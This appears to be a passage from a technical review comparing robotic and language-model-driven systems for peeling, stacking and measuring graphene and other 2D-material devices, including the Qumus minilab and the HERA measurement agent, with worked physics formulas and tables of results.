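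n = (8.85 × 10⁻¹² × 3.9 × 1) / (285 × 10⁻⁹ × 1.60 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 7.6 × 10¹⁴ per square metre,

or 7.6 × 10¹⁰ per square centimetre. That is about one carrier for every 50,000 carbon atoms. The effect is large only because a single sheet of graphene has so few mobile carriers to begin with.

In clean graphene, the resistivity peaks near zero gate voltage. Novoselov and colleagues saw peaks of several thousand ohms that fell to about 100 ohms at high gate voltages. The conductivity, the inverse of resistivity, rose in a nearly straight line on both sides of the peak because each extra volt added the same number of carriers.

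The next table gives a calculated example for a device on 285 nanometres of oxide, with an assumed mobility of 10,000 square centimetres per volt-second and an assumed peak at +10 volts. Positive carriers are called holes.

| Gate voltage | Main carriers | Carriers per cm² | Resistivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 V | Holes | 2.3 × 10¹² | 270 Ω |
| 0 V | Holes | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 820 Ω |
| +10 V | Both | Few | About 6,500 Ω |
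| +20 V | Electrons | 7.6 × 10¹¹ | 820 Ω |
| +40 V | Electrons | 2.3 × 10¹² | 270 Ω |

Away from the peak, the resistivity is 1/(n × e × μ), where μ is the mobility and n is the density of carriers added by moving away from +10 volts. This formula would give an infinite resistivity at the peak, but real graphene still conducts there because heat creates carriers and stray charges nearby create small puddles of electrons and holes. The peak resistivity in the table comes from the minimum conductivity that *Experimental review of graphene* lists for exfoliated graphene on silicon dioxide.

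The resistivity in this example changes by a factor of about 24. A measurement with only two contacts would also include the resistance of the junctions between gold and graphene. If the channel were as long as it is wide and the junctions added a constant 1,000 ohms, the measured resistance would range from 1,270 to 7,500 ohms, a factor of about six. The peak would still be obvious, so a two-contact sweep would be enough to show whether the gate controls the current.

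The result would also help identify a fault. If no current flowed at any gate voltage, the likely causes would be a broken channel or a bad contact. A current that did not change with the gate voltage would suggest that the gate was disconnected or that the supposed graphene was thick graphite, in which the gate's field reaches only the lowest layers. The experimenter would also measure the current into the gate, which should be close to zero. A large gate current would mean that the oxide leaked and the rest of the curve was unreliable.

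A successful sweep would also show how clean the device was, because molecules on or under the graphene can add or remove carriers and so move the peak. Novoselov and colleagues found the peak at large positive voltages in untreated films and could usually bring it close to zero by heating the films in a vacuum. Water vapour added holes, and ammonia added electrons. In the calculated example, a peak at +10 volts means that contamination has added about 7.6 × 10¹¹ holes per square centimetre, since it takes ten volts on the gate to cancel them. Qumus works in ordinary air, so some shift would not be surprising.

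The slope on either side gives the mobility:

μ = (1/C) × (change in conductivity / change in gate voltage)

C is the capacitance per unit area, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ farads per square centimetre for this oxide. In the example, the conductivity rises from 1.2 to 3.65 thousandths of a siemens between +20 and +40 volts, which matches the assumed mobility of about 10,000. Charged impurities reduce the slope. *Experimental review of graphene* describes an experiment in which researchers added potassium atoms to graphene in a vacuum, and the mobility fell in inverse proportion to the number of impurities.

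Mobility would be the most informative measurement of Qumus's transistor. A value of 10,000 to 15,000 would match typical hand-made graphene on oxide and suggest that the robot's handling did no unusual damage. A device with a mobility of 1,000 would still be a working transistor, but the low value would suggest dirt or defects not visible in the photographs. Measuring several devices would be better than measuring one, since Novoselov's samples ranged from 3,000 to 10,000.

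Once the device is wired up, a sweep of 200 gate voltages at one second per reading takes less than four minutes. Other groups have made electrical measurements on stacks that robots built. The sweep would not show whether the channel is a single layer, because Novoselov and colleagues found essentially the same electrical behaviour in films of one, two and three layers. Qumus's colour-based label would still need a separate check, such as a Raman spectrum.

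## What had other robots already done, and what did Qumus do first?

Eight years before Qumus, a robot in Tokyo found graphene flakes and built stacks far taller than the Qumus transistor. Other machines have since peeled graphene, stacked crystals in a vacuum and assembled a superconductor. Qumus appears to be the first such system in which language models directed the work at every stage, from peeling to stacking. Its claims to be first depend on using "AI" only for systems of that kind.

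### Twenty-nine layers in Tokyo

The Tokyo robot, built by Masubuchi and colleagues, consists of an automated microscope that catalogues flakes and a machine that stacks them, both inside a glovebox. In an hour, the microscope's software analysed 12,000 images and found more than 400 single-layer graphene flakes. Fewer than 7% of its detections were false.

Colour alone had not been enough. When the team tried an existing colour-based method, fewer than half of the detections were correct, mainly because it mistook dirt and tape residue for thin flakes. The team therefore added a measure of how uneven each region looks, called its entropy:

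H = −Σ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

Pᵢ is the share of the region's pixels with grey level i. H is 0 if every pixel has the same grey level, and 4 if the pixels are split equally among 16 levels. A clean flake is nearly uniform, while dirt and crumpled crystal are not, so the program discards regions with high entropy.

This is a fixed rule, like the one Qumus uses, but the Tokyo group published better evidence for its thickness labels. The group checked the link between colour and layer number with electrical measurements on graphene of one, two and three layers, and with Raman spectra of molybdenum disulphide. It also kept the oxide thickness within 5% of 290 nanometres and the microscope's lighting constant.

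For the 29-layer stack, the microscope searched 47 chips and catalogued 4,600 graphene flakes and 2,000 hBN flakes. A person chose flakes from this catalogue and arranged them on a computer screen. A robotic arm then fetched one chip at a time, and the software found the chosen flake the way Qumus does, by matching the outlines around it with stored images.

The whole job took less than 32 hours of machine time and less than 6 hours of human work, or about 12 minutes per layer. The group had estimated that building such a stack by hand would take about 120 hours. The carbon layers are called graphene in the paper's abstract but graphite in the figure captions, so they were probably not all single sheets.

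People still did some of the delicate work. The robot brought each flake to within 10 micrometres of the right place, and an operator then confirmed the position and could adjust it to within about 1 micrometre. People also peeled the crystals and released the finished stack, both outside the glovebox. Some blisters formed between the layers, and the group hoped to avoid them with a better stamping method.

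The same robot made at least five smaller structures, including graphene enclosed in hBN and a tungsten disulphide semiconductor with graphene contacts. The group used lithography to add metal electrodes and reported electrical and optical properties that matched the best of the time, so by 2018 a robot could build stacks good enough for experiments.

### A vacuum robot and a shared facility

Mannix and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic four-dimensional pixel assembly of van der Waals solids*, grew 2D materials as continuous films and cut them into tiles of known shape and position, so they did not need to search for flakes. According to Davari and colleagues, the robot worked in a vacuum without an operator, stacked up to 30 layers an hour and built structures of up to 80 layers. Mannix's team used it to measure how the light absorption of molybdenum disulphide changes as the number of layers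 grows from 1 to 17.

The drawback is a narrower choice of materials than peeling allows, because the team designed the process for grown films.

Brookhaven National Laboratory's QPress, short for Quantum Material Press, does the same three jobs as Qumus, peeling crystals with rollers, cataloguing the flakes and stacking them. It works in a glovebox and includes Raman spectroscopy, which the published Qumus work lacks. A platform on six adjustable legs tilts the stamp to squeeze dirt out from between the layers. But people have to carry samples between instruments, and Davari and colleagues rate the system's readiness for autonomous operation as low.

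### A language model in a chemistry laboratory

Language models had also controlled laboratory equipment before Qumus. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that used GPT-4 to plan experiments, search the web and equipment manuals, and write code for a liquid-handling robot and a module that heats and shakes samples. With this equipment, Coscientist carried out two well-known reactions that join carbon atoms.

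During that work, Coscientist used the wrong name for a heater-shaker command. It checked the manual, corrected its program and ran it successfully. People still moved the sample plates between instruments but did not make the experimental decisions.

At least two years before Qumus appeared, other systems had therefore already used a language model to plan an experiment and revise the plan after an error. Qumus applied these methods to a different kind of work, in which robotic arms also carry the samples and a flake made in one job becomes a part for the next. However, Coscientist wrote its own code for the liquid handler, while Qumus relies on ready-made operations.

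### One hundred twisted stacks in Shanxi

Within two days of the Qumus preprint, a group led from Shanxi University in China posted *An AI-driven robotic system for two-dimensional hetero-assemblies* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes a more specialized machine. They report that their robot built 100 stacks in about 200 hours. Each stack had two graphene layers, set at a chosen twist angle, between two sheets of hBN.

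Such stacks are hard to make by hand. Twisted graphene becomes a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, only when the twist angle is within about 0.2° of 1.1°. Li and colleagues cite yields below one in twenty for some earlier studies of these devices.

People peeled the graphene and hBN onto chips and cut each graphene flake in two with a laser. Both halves came from one crystal, so their lattices started out aligned. A user set the target angle between the halves, and software planned the arrangement from the outlines of the flakes. The robot then picked up the top hBN and the first half, turned the stage by that angle, picked up the second half and added the bottom hBN. One stack took up to 90 minutes.

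About 52.4% of the stacks came within 0.1° of the target angle, and 49.5% had a sideways error of less than 2 micrometres. The angles come from photographs, with the straight laser-cut edges as a guide. They show how accurately the robot placed the two pieces, but the layers can slip afterwards, and even a small rotation between the atomic lattices matters a great deal.

A better check uses the moiré pattern, a larger repeating pattern that appears when two similar lattices overlap at a small angle. Its period is approximately

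λ = a/θ

where a is graphene's lattice constant, 0.246 nanometres, and θ is the twist in radians. A twist of 1.1° is 0.0192 radians, so the period should be 12.8 nanometres. The group measured about 12 nanometres in one stack with an atomic force microscope, which corresponds to 1.17°.

Measured this way, the stacks aimed at 1.1° were typically off by about 0.5° in either direction, more than twice the tolerance. The number of stacks is six in the main text but 14 in a figure caption. The researchers left out stacks whose pattern was very uneven or undetectable, so the true spread may be wider. The 52.4% figure is therefore not the share of stacks that would make good superconductors.

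The one device that the group studied in detail shows how much the layers can move. The microscope gave a twist of about 1.3° before the robot added the last hBN sheet, and electrical measurements later gave about 1.1°. In the electrical method, the experimenter finds the density of charge, n, at which every cell of the moiré pattern holds four electrons. Smaller twists have larger cells and so need fewer electrons per unit area:

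θ = a × √(√3 × n / 8)

The measured density of 2.65 × 10¹² per square centimetre gives an angle of 0.0186 radians, or 1.07°. Other parts of the device gave angles up to 1.19°.

After the robot had finished, people etched the stack, attached metal contacts along its edges and added a gold gate. They first checked at room temperature that the gate controlled the current. They then cooled the device, found superconductivity near 1 kelvin, and tested how it responded to larger currents and magnetic fields. Superconductivity in twisted graphene is sensitive to dirt and uneven angles, so finding it is strong evidence that the robot can build a high-quality stack, though one device isn't enough to tell how often it does so.

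The robot also learned from its own records. If the stamp's contact edge advances unsteadily, it can trap bubbles or damage the flake. The group logged about 70 stacks and used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good outcomes, to control this edge better. In their method, Soft Actor-Critic, one part of the program proposes changes to the stamp's height and the temperature, and another part estimates from past runs how well each change will work.

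Before training, the edge moved at widely varying speeds. Afterwards, most speeds clustered around the target of half a micrometre per second. This is better evidence of learning than Qumus's five peels, because it compares many measurements from before and after training. But the skill is narrower, and the published comparison covers the edge's speed, not the share of stacks with the right twist.

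### How the machines compare

The table sets Qumus beside the four stacking systems.

| | Masubuchi and colleagues | Mannix and colleagues | QPress | Li and colleagues | Qumus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeling | People | Not needed | Machine | People | Machine |
| Search | Machine | Not needed | Machine | Machine locates supplied flakes | Machine |
| Design | A person with layout software | People | People | Software, for a target set by the user | Agents with layout software |
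| Stacking | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Who or what decides the next step | Program and operator | Program | Mostly people | Program with some learned control | Language models |
| Human help during the work | Confirming each alignment, final release | None during stacking | Moving samples | None reported during stacking | Probably the final solvent wash |
| Stacks or devices | One of 29 layers, at least five smaller | Several, up to 80 layers | Several | 100 stacks, one device studied in detail | One two-layer transistor shown |
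| Electrical tests | Yes | Mainly optical tests | Yes | Yes, including superconductivity | None published |
| Inert gas or vacuum | Glovebox | Vacuum | Glovebox | No | No |

Qumus has made fewer and simpler devices than the other robots, with less evidence that they work, but it covers the whole sequence of steps. In their August 2026 review, Davari and colleagues write that most machines in the field still automate a single step, and that full automation requires peeling, identification, transfer and stacking in one coordinated workflow. They name the Tokyo robot and QPress as the main exceptions, but the Tokyo robot doesn't automate peeling, and QPress needs people to move samples.

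The review does not discuss Qumus, which fills both gaps. But Qumus has not yet demonstrated the complete sequence in a single run, because the transistor used graphene from stock.

### Was it the first AI to make graphene?

Shi and colleagues claim the first "AI-creation of graphene", but the tape machine of Courtney and colleagues had already peeled graphene. According to Davari and colleagues, it reliably produced more than three large flakes per run. Software then identified the flakes, but people decided which settings to test, so few would say that an AI had made that graphene.

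The claim becomes doubtful if "AI" includes any program that learns from results and chooses the next experiment. Yang's robot did this when it searched for better peeling recipes, though it worked with other 2D materials. Under this broad definition, an AI had already made graphene in *Towards AI-driven autonomous growth of 2D materials based on a graphene case study*, by Sabattini and colleagues (2025), which Li and colleagues cite. A neural network repeatedly adjusted the recipe for growing graphene, and Raman spectra provided the score for each attempt.

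The claim probably holds under a narrower definition, in which an AI must take a request in ordinary language, decide what work it requires, direct the machines and judge whether the result is what the user wanted. Neither Sabattini's network nor Yang's optimizer does all of this, and none of the machines that Davari and colleagues compare runs on a language model. Coscientist comes close to meeting the definition, but it made organic molecules.

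Shi and colleagues defend the narrower definition by arguing that earlier automated systems were tools, because they could not reason about a goal or make a new plan when something went wrong. If someone had removed a chip from the Tokyo robot, an operator would have had to fix the problem, whereas Qumus detected the loss and started again.

The argument is less convincing as a sharp distinction between tools and experimentalists. Yang's optimizer changed its plan after every trial, and the Shanxi robot adjusts its movements as it works, although both adapt only within a task that people have defined. Qumus has a wider range of choices, but people also set its limits, including the basic operations and the permitted settings. Coscientist could already reason about a goal and correct a failed plan, so the argument separates Qumus from earlier graphene robots but not from earlier laboratories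 run by language models.

### Was it the first AI to build a transistor?

The second claim is that Qumus achieved the first "AI-fabrication of complex nanodevices", including atomically thin transistors made by stacking. Here too, robots had already done much of the physical work. The Tokyo robot stacked graphene between sheets of hBN in 2018, and people then turned the stacks into devices they could measure.

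In Tokyo, however, a person picked the flakes and drew the design, while Qumus's agents did both with layout software. The published record supports the claim of "AI-fabrication" if the term means that language models made these decisions, though people made the contacts and nobody has reported a gate sweep.

If the phrase covers any robot that uses machine learning, the Shanxi group has a competing claim, because its stacking software uses neural networks to recognize flakes and its device responds to a gate. The two preprints appeared almost together, so their dates are weak evidence of which group finished a device first. "Complex" is also a strong word for two layers on ready-made contacts, since other robots had stacked 29 and 80 layers.

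### Speed, air and new contact patterns

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the minilab's speed is limited and that its lack of a glovebox restricts the materials it can handle. Qumus needed about 90 minutes to make its two-layer transistor. In that time, the Shanxi robot can stack four layers, the Tokyo robot about six and the vacuum robot up to 45. The comparison is slightly unfair because Qumus's time includes planning and design, though these probably account for little of it.

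Qumus could probably work faster without new hardware by peeling one chip while it searches another, since the two jobs use different halves of the bench. In the five-run search, however, it would have had to choose the next recipe before seeing the previous result. This approach would suit a laboratory that just wants a large stock of flakes.

Qumus's lack of a glovebox matters more for research. Masubuchi and colleagues built their robot inside one so that it could handle air-sensitive crystals such as niobium diselenide, a superconductor, and chromium triiodide, a magnet. Qumus can use the materials that first made the field famous, but many current experiments need air-sensitive ones.

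A cheaper partial solution is to blow argon over the sample during stacking. Davari and colleagues cite a study in which this gave graphene stacks fewer bubbles and higher mobility. The argon would not protect a chip while Qumus peels it, stores it or carries it across the bench, so the most sensitive crystals would still need a sealed enclosure such as a glovebox. The compact minilab might fit inside one, but the solvent wash would have to stay separate because solvent vapours wear out the filters that remove oxygen and water.

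The ready-made contacts are another limit. Most experiments need contacts and gates drawn to fit one particular stack, and people still do most of this drawing by hand, according to Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Domain advantage in two-dimensional quantum-device design with multi-modal agentic harness*. They gave AI agents 54 design tasks based on 18 real stacks. With ordinary coding tools, GPT-5.6-sol passed 13 of the 54, including only one of the 18 that required a full design from microscope images.

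The main difficulty was tracing the flakes. Miao and colleagues then gave the same model a set of specialized tools called QlayBot. The model marked points inside a flake, other software proposed outlines, and the model chose one. With these tools, it passed 44 tasks, including 16 of the 18 full designs, but the runs took about five times as long and cost about seven times as much.

Qumus also uses software for the tracing, so an agent like the Device Expert could probably design custom contacts with suitable tools. A laboratory would still need lithography equipment, or a person to operate it, to make the contacts.

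### Code, data and repetition

Shi and colleagues promise to release the Qumus code on GitHub, but the preprint has a placeholder instead of a link. An undated directory entry for Qumus still lists the release as forthcoming. The team offers its data on request and has posted demonstration videos on its website. The directory lists no follow-up papers, and it is unclear whether another laboratory has tried to repeat the work.

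Without the code, another group would have to write its own control software and most of its agents' instructions, since the preprint includes only excerpts. The full logs would be useful even to people without a robot, because they could show what Qumus changed between runs. Li and colleagues also offer their code and data only on request.

The Tokyo group published its source code and a diagram of the hardware connections in 2018. But Masubuchi and colleagues warned that a complete description of the machine was "virtually impossible" because it contained many hand-made parts, and they asked anyone who wanted to copy it to contact them. Eight years later, Davari and colleagues praised the robot as a model of open design but found only limited progress beyond it.

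## Can AI also measure such devices and draw conclusions from them?

AI agents have measured devices more complex than the Qumus transistor and drawn sound conclusions, but people built those devices, wired them and put them in the refrigerator.

Shi and colleagues' work ends with the assembled stack, so it does not demonstrate the steps that follow in a typical experiment. Researchers shape the stack, add metal contacts and connect them to wires. They then cool the device, often to within a few degrees of absolute zero, because heat blurs the effects they want to see. The resistance depends on the gate voltages, the magnetic field and the temperature, and researchers must choose which combinations to measure because they don't have time to try them all. Finally, they decide which explanation fits the data.

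### Drawing the contacts

Miao and colleagues had AI agents design a Hall bar, a strip with contacts along its sides and at its ends. Each design needed eight contacts and connections to two gates. The three types of task show where GPT-5.6-sol failed with ordinary coding tools and how much the specialized QlayBot tools helped.

| Task | Ordinary tools | QlayBot |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the flakes in microscope images | 0 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
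| Design a device from supplied outlines | 12 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Design a device from the images alone | 1 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The model could usually design a device once it had the outlines. With QlayBot, it passed more full-design tasks than tracing tasks because a slightly wrong outline can still leave every contact in the right place. Claude Opus 5 had the best result with ordinary tools, passing 23 of the 54 tasks.

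The comparison somewhat favours QlayBot because its results combine several recovery runs, while the same model with ordinary tools had a single run. QlayBot's own checks were also unreliable. In three failed tasks, a layout passed these checks but failed the independent evaluation. The checks relied on outlines that the agent had traced, so they could not detect errors in those outlines.

### What the oscillations show

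Two groups have used agents to measure finished devices, and both rely on the same effect. In a strong magnetic field, electrons in a clean 2D material move in loops, and the resistance rises and falls as the field changes. These Shubnikov–de Haas oscillations repeat at regular intervals when plotted against 1/B, where B is the magnetic field. Their frequency F gives the number of electrons per unit area:

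n = g × e × F / h

Here e is the charge of an electron, h is Planck's constant and g is the number of equivalent electron states, usually four in graphene. Electrons in different energy bands produce different frequencies, so the set of frequencies shows which bands are occupied. A Landau fan is a map of the resistance over many densities and fields, and it can take hours to record.

### Six-day campaigns on molybdenum disulphide

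A group at the University of Delaware gave AI agents control of a dilution refrigerator, which cools devices to a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurement campaigns of up to six days on devices made of molybdenum disulphide. A user typed a short instruction, such as a request to measure the energy gap between two bands in a single layer. Agents running on GPT-5.5 then planned the measurements, analysed the data and wrote a report.

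The agents followed written "skills" that work as a decision tree, dividing an experiment into narrow questions, each with numerical criteria for an acceptable answer. One agent designs a measurement to answer the current question. Ordinary software then waits for the instruments to finish, because a measurement can take longer than an agent's session. Another agent analyses the data and decides whether to go on to the next question, repeat the measurement or give up on the device.

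For a single layer, the agents first found that the device began to conduct at a gate voltage of 0.43 volts. They then recorded a Landau fan, picked out two candidate frequencies and confirmed them with separate sweeps of the field. They measured the Hall resistance (the sideways voltage divided by the current) to get the total electron density, compared this density with the formula above, and found that g was 2 for both frequencies. The second frequency appeared only above 1.4 volts, where electrons began to fill the upper band.

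At that point the density was about 3.4 × 10¹² per square centimetre. The gap between the bands is the energy needed to fill the lower band that far:

E = πħ²n / m

Here ħ is h/2π and m is the effective mass of the electrons. The result was 13 thousandths of an electronvolt. The agents took the mass from earlier research instead of measuring it. The reported numbers imply a mass of about 0.63 times that of a free electron. If the true mass were 10% higher, the gap would be 9% smaller.

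The agents also dealt sensibly with a poor device. When they found no clear frequencies in its Landau fan, they checked again at two gate voltages, then skipped the remaining steps and reported that they could not accept any result. Bauer and colleagues say this resembles a human experimentalist more than a fixed procedure, but the skills already gave the agents the option to stop.

Devices with two layers were harder, because electrons can occupy either layer and several kinds of band. The agents worked out the thickness of the insulating hBN sheets and mapped the resistance at 6, 9 and 13 tesla. They used these data to draw a diagram of which layers and bands the electrons occupy at each density and electric field.

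Experts had to help write the skills because published papers rarely explain how to run such a study step by step or when to abandon a step. The questions also change with the device. With a single layer, for example, there is no need to ask which layer the electrons are in. The group wrote a first version of the skills from its own experience, then had the agents rehearse on existing data while an expert decided what to revise. Preparing the agents for a new type of device therefore requires an expert's time and suitable earlier measurements. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their agents mainly carry out and adapt workflows that experts have defined. The group does not report a blinded comparison of the agents with a human expert.

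### A blinded trial on stacking order

Gomez, Bittner and colleagues made such a comparison in *HERA* (2026). The HERA agent, built at Stanford University and the SLAC laboratory, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. It can use 29 measurement recipes, totalling about 45,000 words, along with worked examples, research papers and programs that calculate the expected frequencies.

The task in the trial was to determine how the sheets in two graphene devices were offset from one another. Each sheet can sit in one of three positions, labelled A, B and C. Three sheets can have the order ABA, called Bernal stacking, or ABC, called rhombohedral stacking. Rhombohedral graphene can become a superconductor, but it may slip into the more stable Bernal order during assembly, so researchers have to check the finished device.

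An expert measured both devices first and sealed the conclusions by registering a cryptographic fingerprint of each. Neither HERA nor its operator knew these conclusions. HERA received each device already cooled, along with a description of the device and instruments and a list of the possible stacking orders.

At the density that HERA chose for the three-layer device, theory predicts a single frequency of 18.0 tesla for ABC and two frequencies, 2.3 and 15.7 tesla, for ABA. HERA found one frequency near 16 tesla. This suggested ABA, but the density was uncertain by about 10%, and the two higher predictions differ by only 13%. The frequency at 2.3 tesla would have settled the question, but HERA's Landau fan covered only 1.6 to 5 tesla. The number of oscillations in that range is

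2.3 × (1/1.6 − 1/5) ≈ 1,

which is too few to identify a frequency. HERA's library says that a feature counts as absent only if the measurement could have revealed it, so HERA treated the lower frequency as unresolved.

It then warmed the device in stages and measured how quickly the oscillations faded, because those of heavier electrons fade sooner. This gave an effective electron mass of 0.049 times the mass of a free electron. Theory gives 0.060 for the relevant band in ABA and 0.11 for ABC, so HERA concluded that the stacking order was ABA. The operator, who still did not know the expert's answer, asked for a finer fan, which revealed the missing lower frequency.

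For both devices, HERA identified the same stacking order as the expert, with the same level of confidence. It needed 16 hours of active time for the three-layer device and 13 for the four-layer one. It stopped once because a gate was leaking current, and waited overnight until the operator judged the leak acceptable.

The trial was carefully designed but small. Both devices had Bernal stacking, so an agent that always chose Bernal would also have matched the expert. The expert also supervised the project and helped write the recipes. The agreement therefore shows that HERA can apply this laboratory's methods, but it is weaker evidence that the conclusions are correct. During development, three sessions with identical instructions on another three-layer device did not all reach the same conclusion, because the lower ABA frequency was too hard to resolve.

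### What happened without the recipes

Gomez and colleagues then tested how much HERA depended on its library. Two models measured the four-layer device with the full library and again with only the software tools. The table includes the original trial. The expert's answer was ABAB, the Bernal order for four layers.

| Model | Library | Conclusion | Active hours | Expert's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
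| Fable 5 (trial) | Full | ABAB | 12.9 | Answers the question |
| Fable 5 (repeat) | Full | ABAB | 14.4 | Needs some reanalysis |
| Opus 5 | Full | ABAB, at lower confidence | 5.5 | Answers the question, after an extra fan that the operator requested |
| Fable 5 | Tools only | ABAB | 3.9 | Needs new measurements |
| Opus 5 | Tools only | ABCA | 4.1 | Does not answer the question |

Without the recipes, both models chose sensible measurements but took too little data. In all five sessions, the models also misread a pair of resistance peaks, a feature that no recipe covered. They attributed the peaks to regions with different electron densities, but four-layer Bernal graphene produces such peaks naturally. With the full library, the models still inferred the stacking order from the oscillation frequencies, so the misreading did not affect that answer. Without the recipes, however, Opus 5 treated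 one peak as evidence against Bernal (ABAB) stacking.

The difference in reasoning quality is less certain. The expert graded 151 claims from the six live sessions, and a second expert graded 56 of them without knowing which session each came from. By the second expert's grades, every session with the full library still scored higher than both sessions without it, but the narrowest margin was 0.804 to 0.802.

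A larger test by Gomez and colleagues gives better evidence. They gave six models the record of an earlier session and asked them to design the next Landau fan, without running it. A scoring program estimated the chance that each of 239 designs could distinguish the stacking orders, and gave zero to any that would take more than eight hours. Access to the full library of recipes raised every model's average score, by 0.43 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, and cut the median planned time from 5.5 to 4.4 hours. Opus 5.5 gained only 0.18, because it already designed good fans without the recipes. The test covered how well the models plan measurements, but not how well they interpret the results.

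### The superconductor that HERA missed

HERA also looked for superconductivity in a double layer of graphene placed against tungsten diselenide. The expert already knew that the device was a superconductor within a narrow range of electron densities and electric fields, and spent a few hours writing a recipe and descriptions of the device and instruments.

After an initial session, the team added the expected location of the superconducting region to the recipe, which had previously only cited a paper containing it. In the next session, HERA still stopped searching just short of that region and concluded that the device was not a superconductor. The operator pointed out that HERA had not covered the full permitted range of gate voltages. HERA then searched further and found the superconductor. The team added a second correction, advising HERA to cover the whole range before reaching a negative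 conclusion.

HERA found the superconductor in later sessions. In the sixth, it worked for 12.6 hours without human help. It reported a transition temperature of 0.26 to 0.29 kelvin and a critical current of 28 billionths of an ampere, above which the superconductivity breaks down. A reference session with a person involved gave about 0.23 kelvin and 36 to 37 billionths of an ampere.

This was the only session where HERA ran the instruments itself, needed no help and reached a firm conclusion. In the other session where it controlled the instruments, the operator intervened three times and ended the work before the temperature measurements. HERA did more of the scientific work here than AI did on the Shanxi robot's superconducting device, which people measured. But HERA had been told where to look and confirmed a known result, so this is not yet evidence that it could discover an unknown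 superconductor.

### Growing crystals and placing molecules

Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University also used AI to choose the settings for growing single layers of molybdenum disulphide and two related semiconductors by chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a solid film. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese news profile of Wang, reports that the first attempt worked, although students had expected months of trial and error. The group gave the AI published recipes and the limits of the lab's equipment, because a recipe that works in one furnace may fail in another.

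For another layered material, an MXene, the AI suggested using hexachloroethane, a fairly stable powder, instead of titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with air. It also proposed more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers saw a signal typical of the material they wanted, but they still have to confirm its atomic structure.

These results are promising, but a single successful attempt is little evidence of how often a recipe works. A computer scientist at the National University of Singapore told Sun that the next test is to turn one success into a stable success rate. Wang does not call the process a fully closed loop, because people still play an important part in it.

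In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AI to place single carbon monoxide molecules on very cold copper. They worked with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose fine metal tip can image a surface and drag molecules across it. Wrong settings can leave a molecule behind or damage the tip.

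A detection program located the molecules, and another program assigned each one to a target. A third program, trained by reinforcement learning, chose the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip. If a molecule fell short of its target, the reward was

10 × (1 − remaining distance / starting distance).

A molecule that started 5 nanometres from its target and ended 1 nanometre away earned 8 points, while one that reached its target earned 100. The program first learned from moves with randomly chosen settings, then kept learning while it built the structure.

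The finished pattern had 37 carbon monoxide molecules. The molecules disturb electrons on the copper surface, and their triangular grid leaves a honeycomb of gaps, so the electrons behave somewhat as they do in graphene. The researchers checked this with the same microscope and found a dip in conductance at about 80 millivolts, as expected at the Dirac point, the energy at which graphene's two main bands meet.

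AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a reposted government press release, reports a total of about 900 moves over 25 hours. It describes the system as working "without a human operator" but later says a person sometimes had to restore the tip. The paper confirms that people intervened. They also retrained the program after fitting a new tip, so what it had learned did not fully carry over.

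### What a closed loop would need

At Oak Ridge, one instrument both built the structure and measured it. Stacked devices need separate machines for stacking, lithography and cooling. In the Delaware and Stanford studies, the agents started only after someone had put the device in the refrigerator.

Measurement would probably be the slowest step. HERA spent 13 to 16 hours measuring each device in the blinded trial, about ten times as long as Qumus took to assemble its transistor. Better planning would shorten the measurements, as would the software planned for HERA that adjusts a measurement while it runs.

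New materials would be harder to automate than familiar ones. An expert prepared HERA for a different device in only a few hours, but already knew what the device would do. An unfamiliar material may well show features that no recipe covers, like the resistance peaks that every four-layer session misread. A mistake in a shared recipe could also affect every later session, so a person reviews each change to HERA's library.

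The loop would also need independent checks. If a stacking robot had acted directly on HERA's early failure to find superconductivity, it might have abandoned a good design. Human review is slow, since the expert took 8 to 12 hours to grade the 151 claims from HERA's six sessions. Checks that use the agent's own assumptions are faster but can repeat its mistakes, as QlayBot's did.

Finally, the measurements would have to influence what the robot builds next. This has not happened in any of these device studies, but HERA's four-layer device shows how it could work. Researchers had selected a rhombohedral region of graphene, but the finished device had Bernal stacking, probably because the layers slipped during assembly. A stacking robot could respond by changing how it picks up the next flake. For another device, the Stanford researchers tried to control the stacking order by choosing the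 direction in which the stamp made contact. A robot could test several directions and use HERA's measurements to compare them. Gomez and colleagues are still developing the part of HERA that would choose which hypotheses to test.
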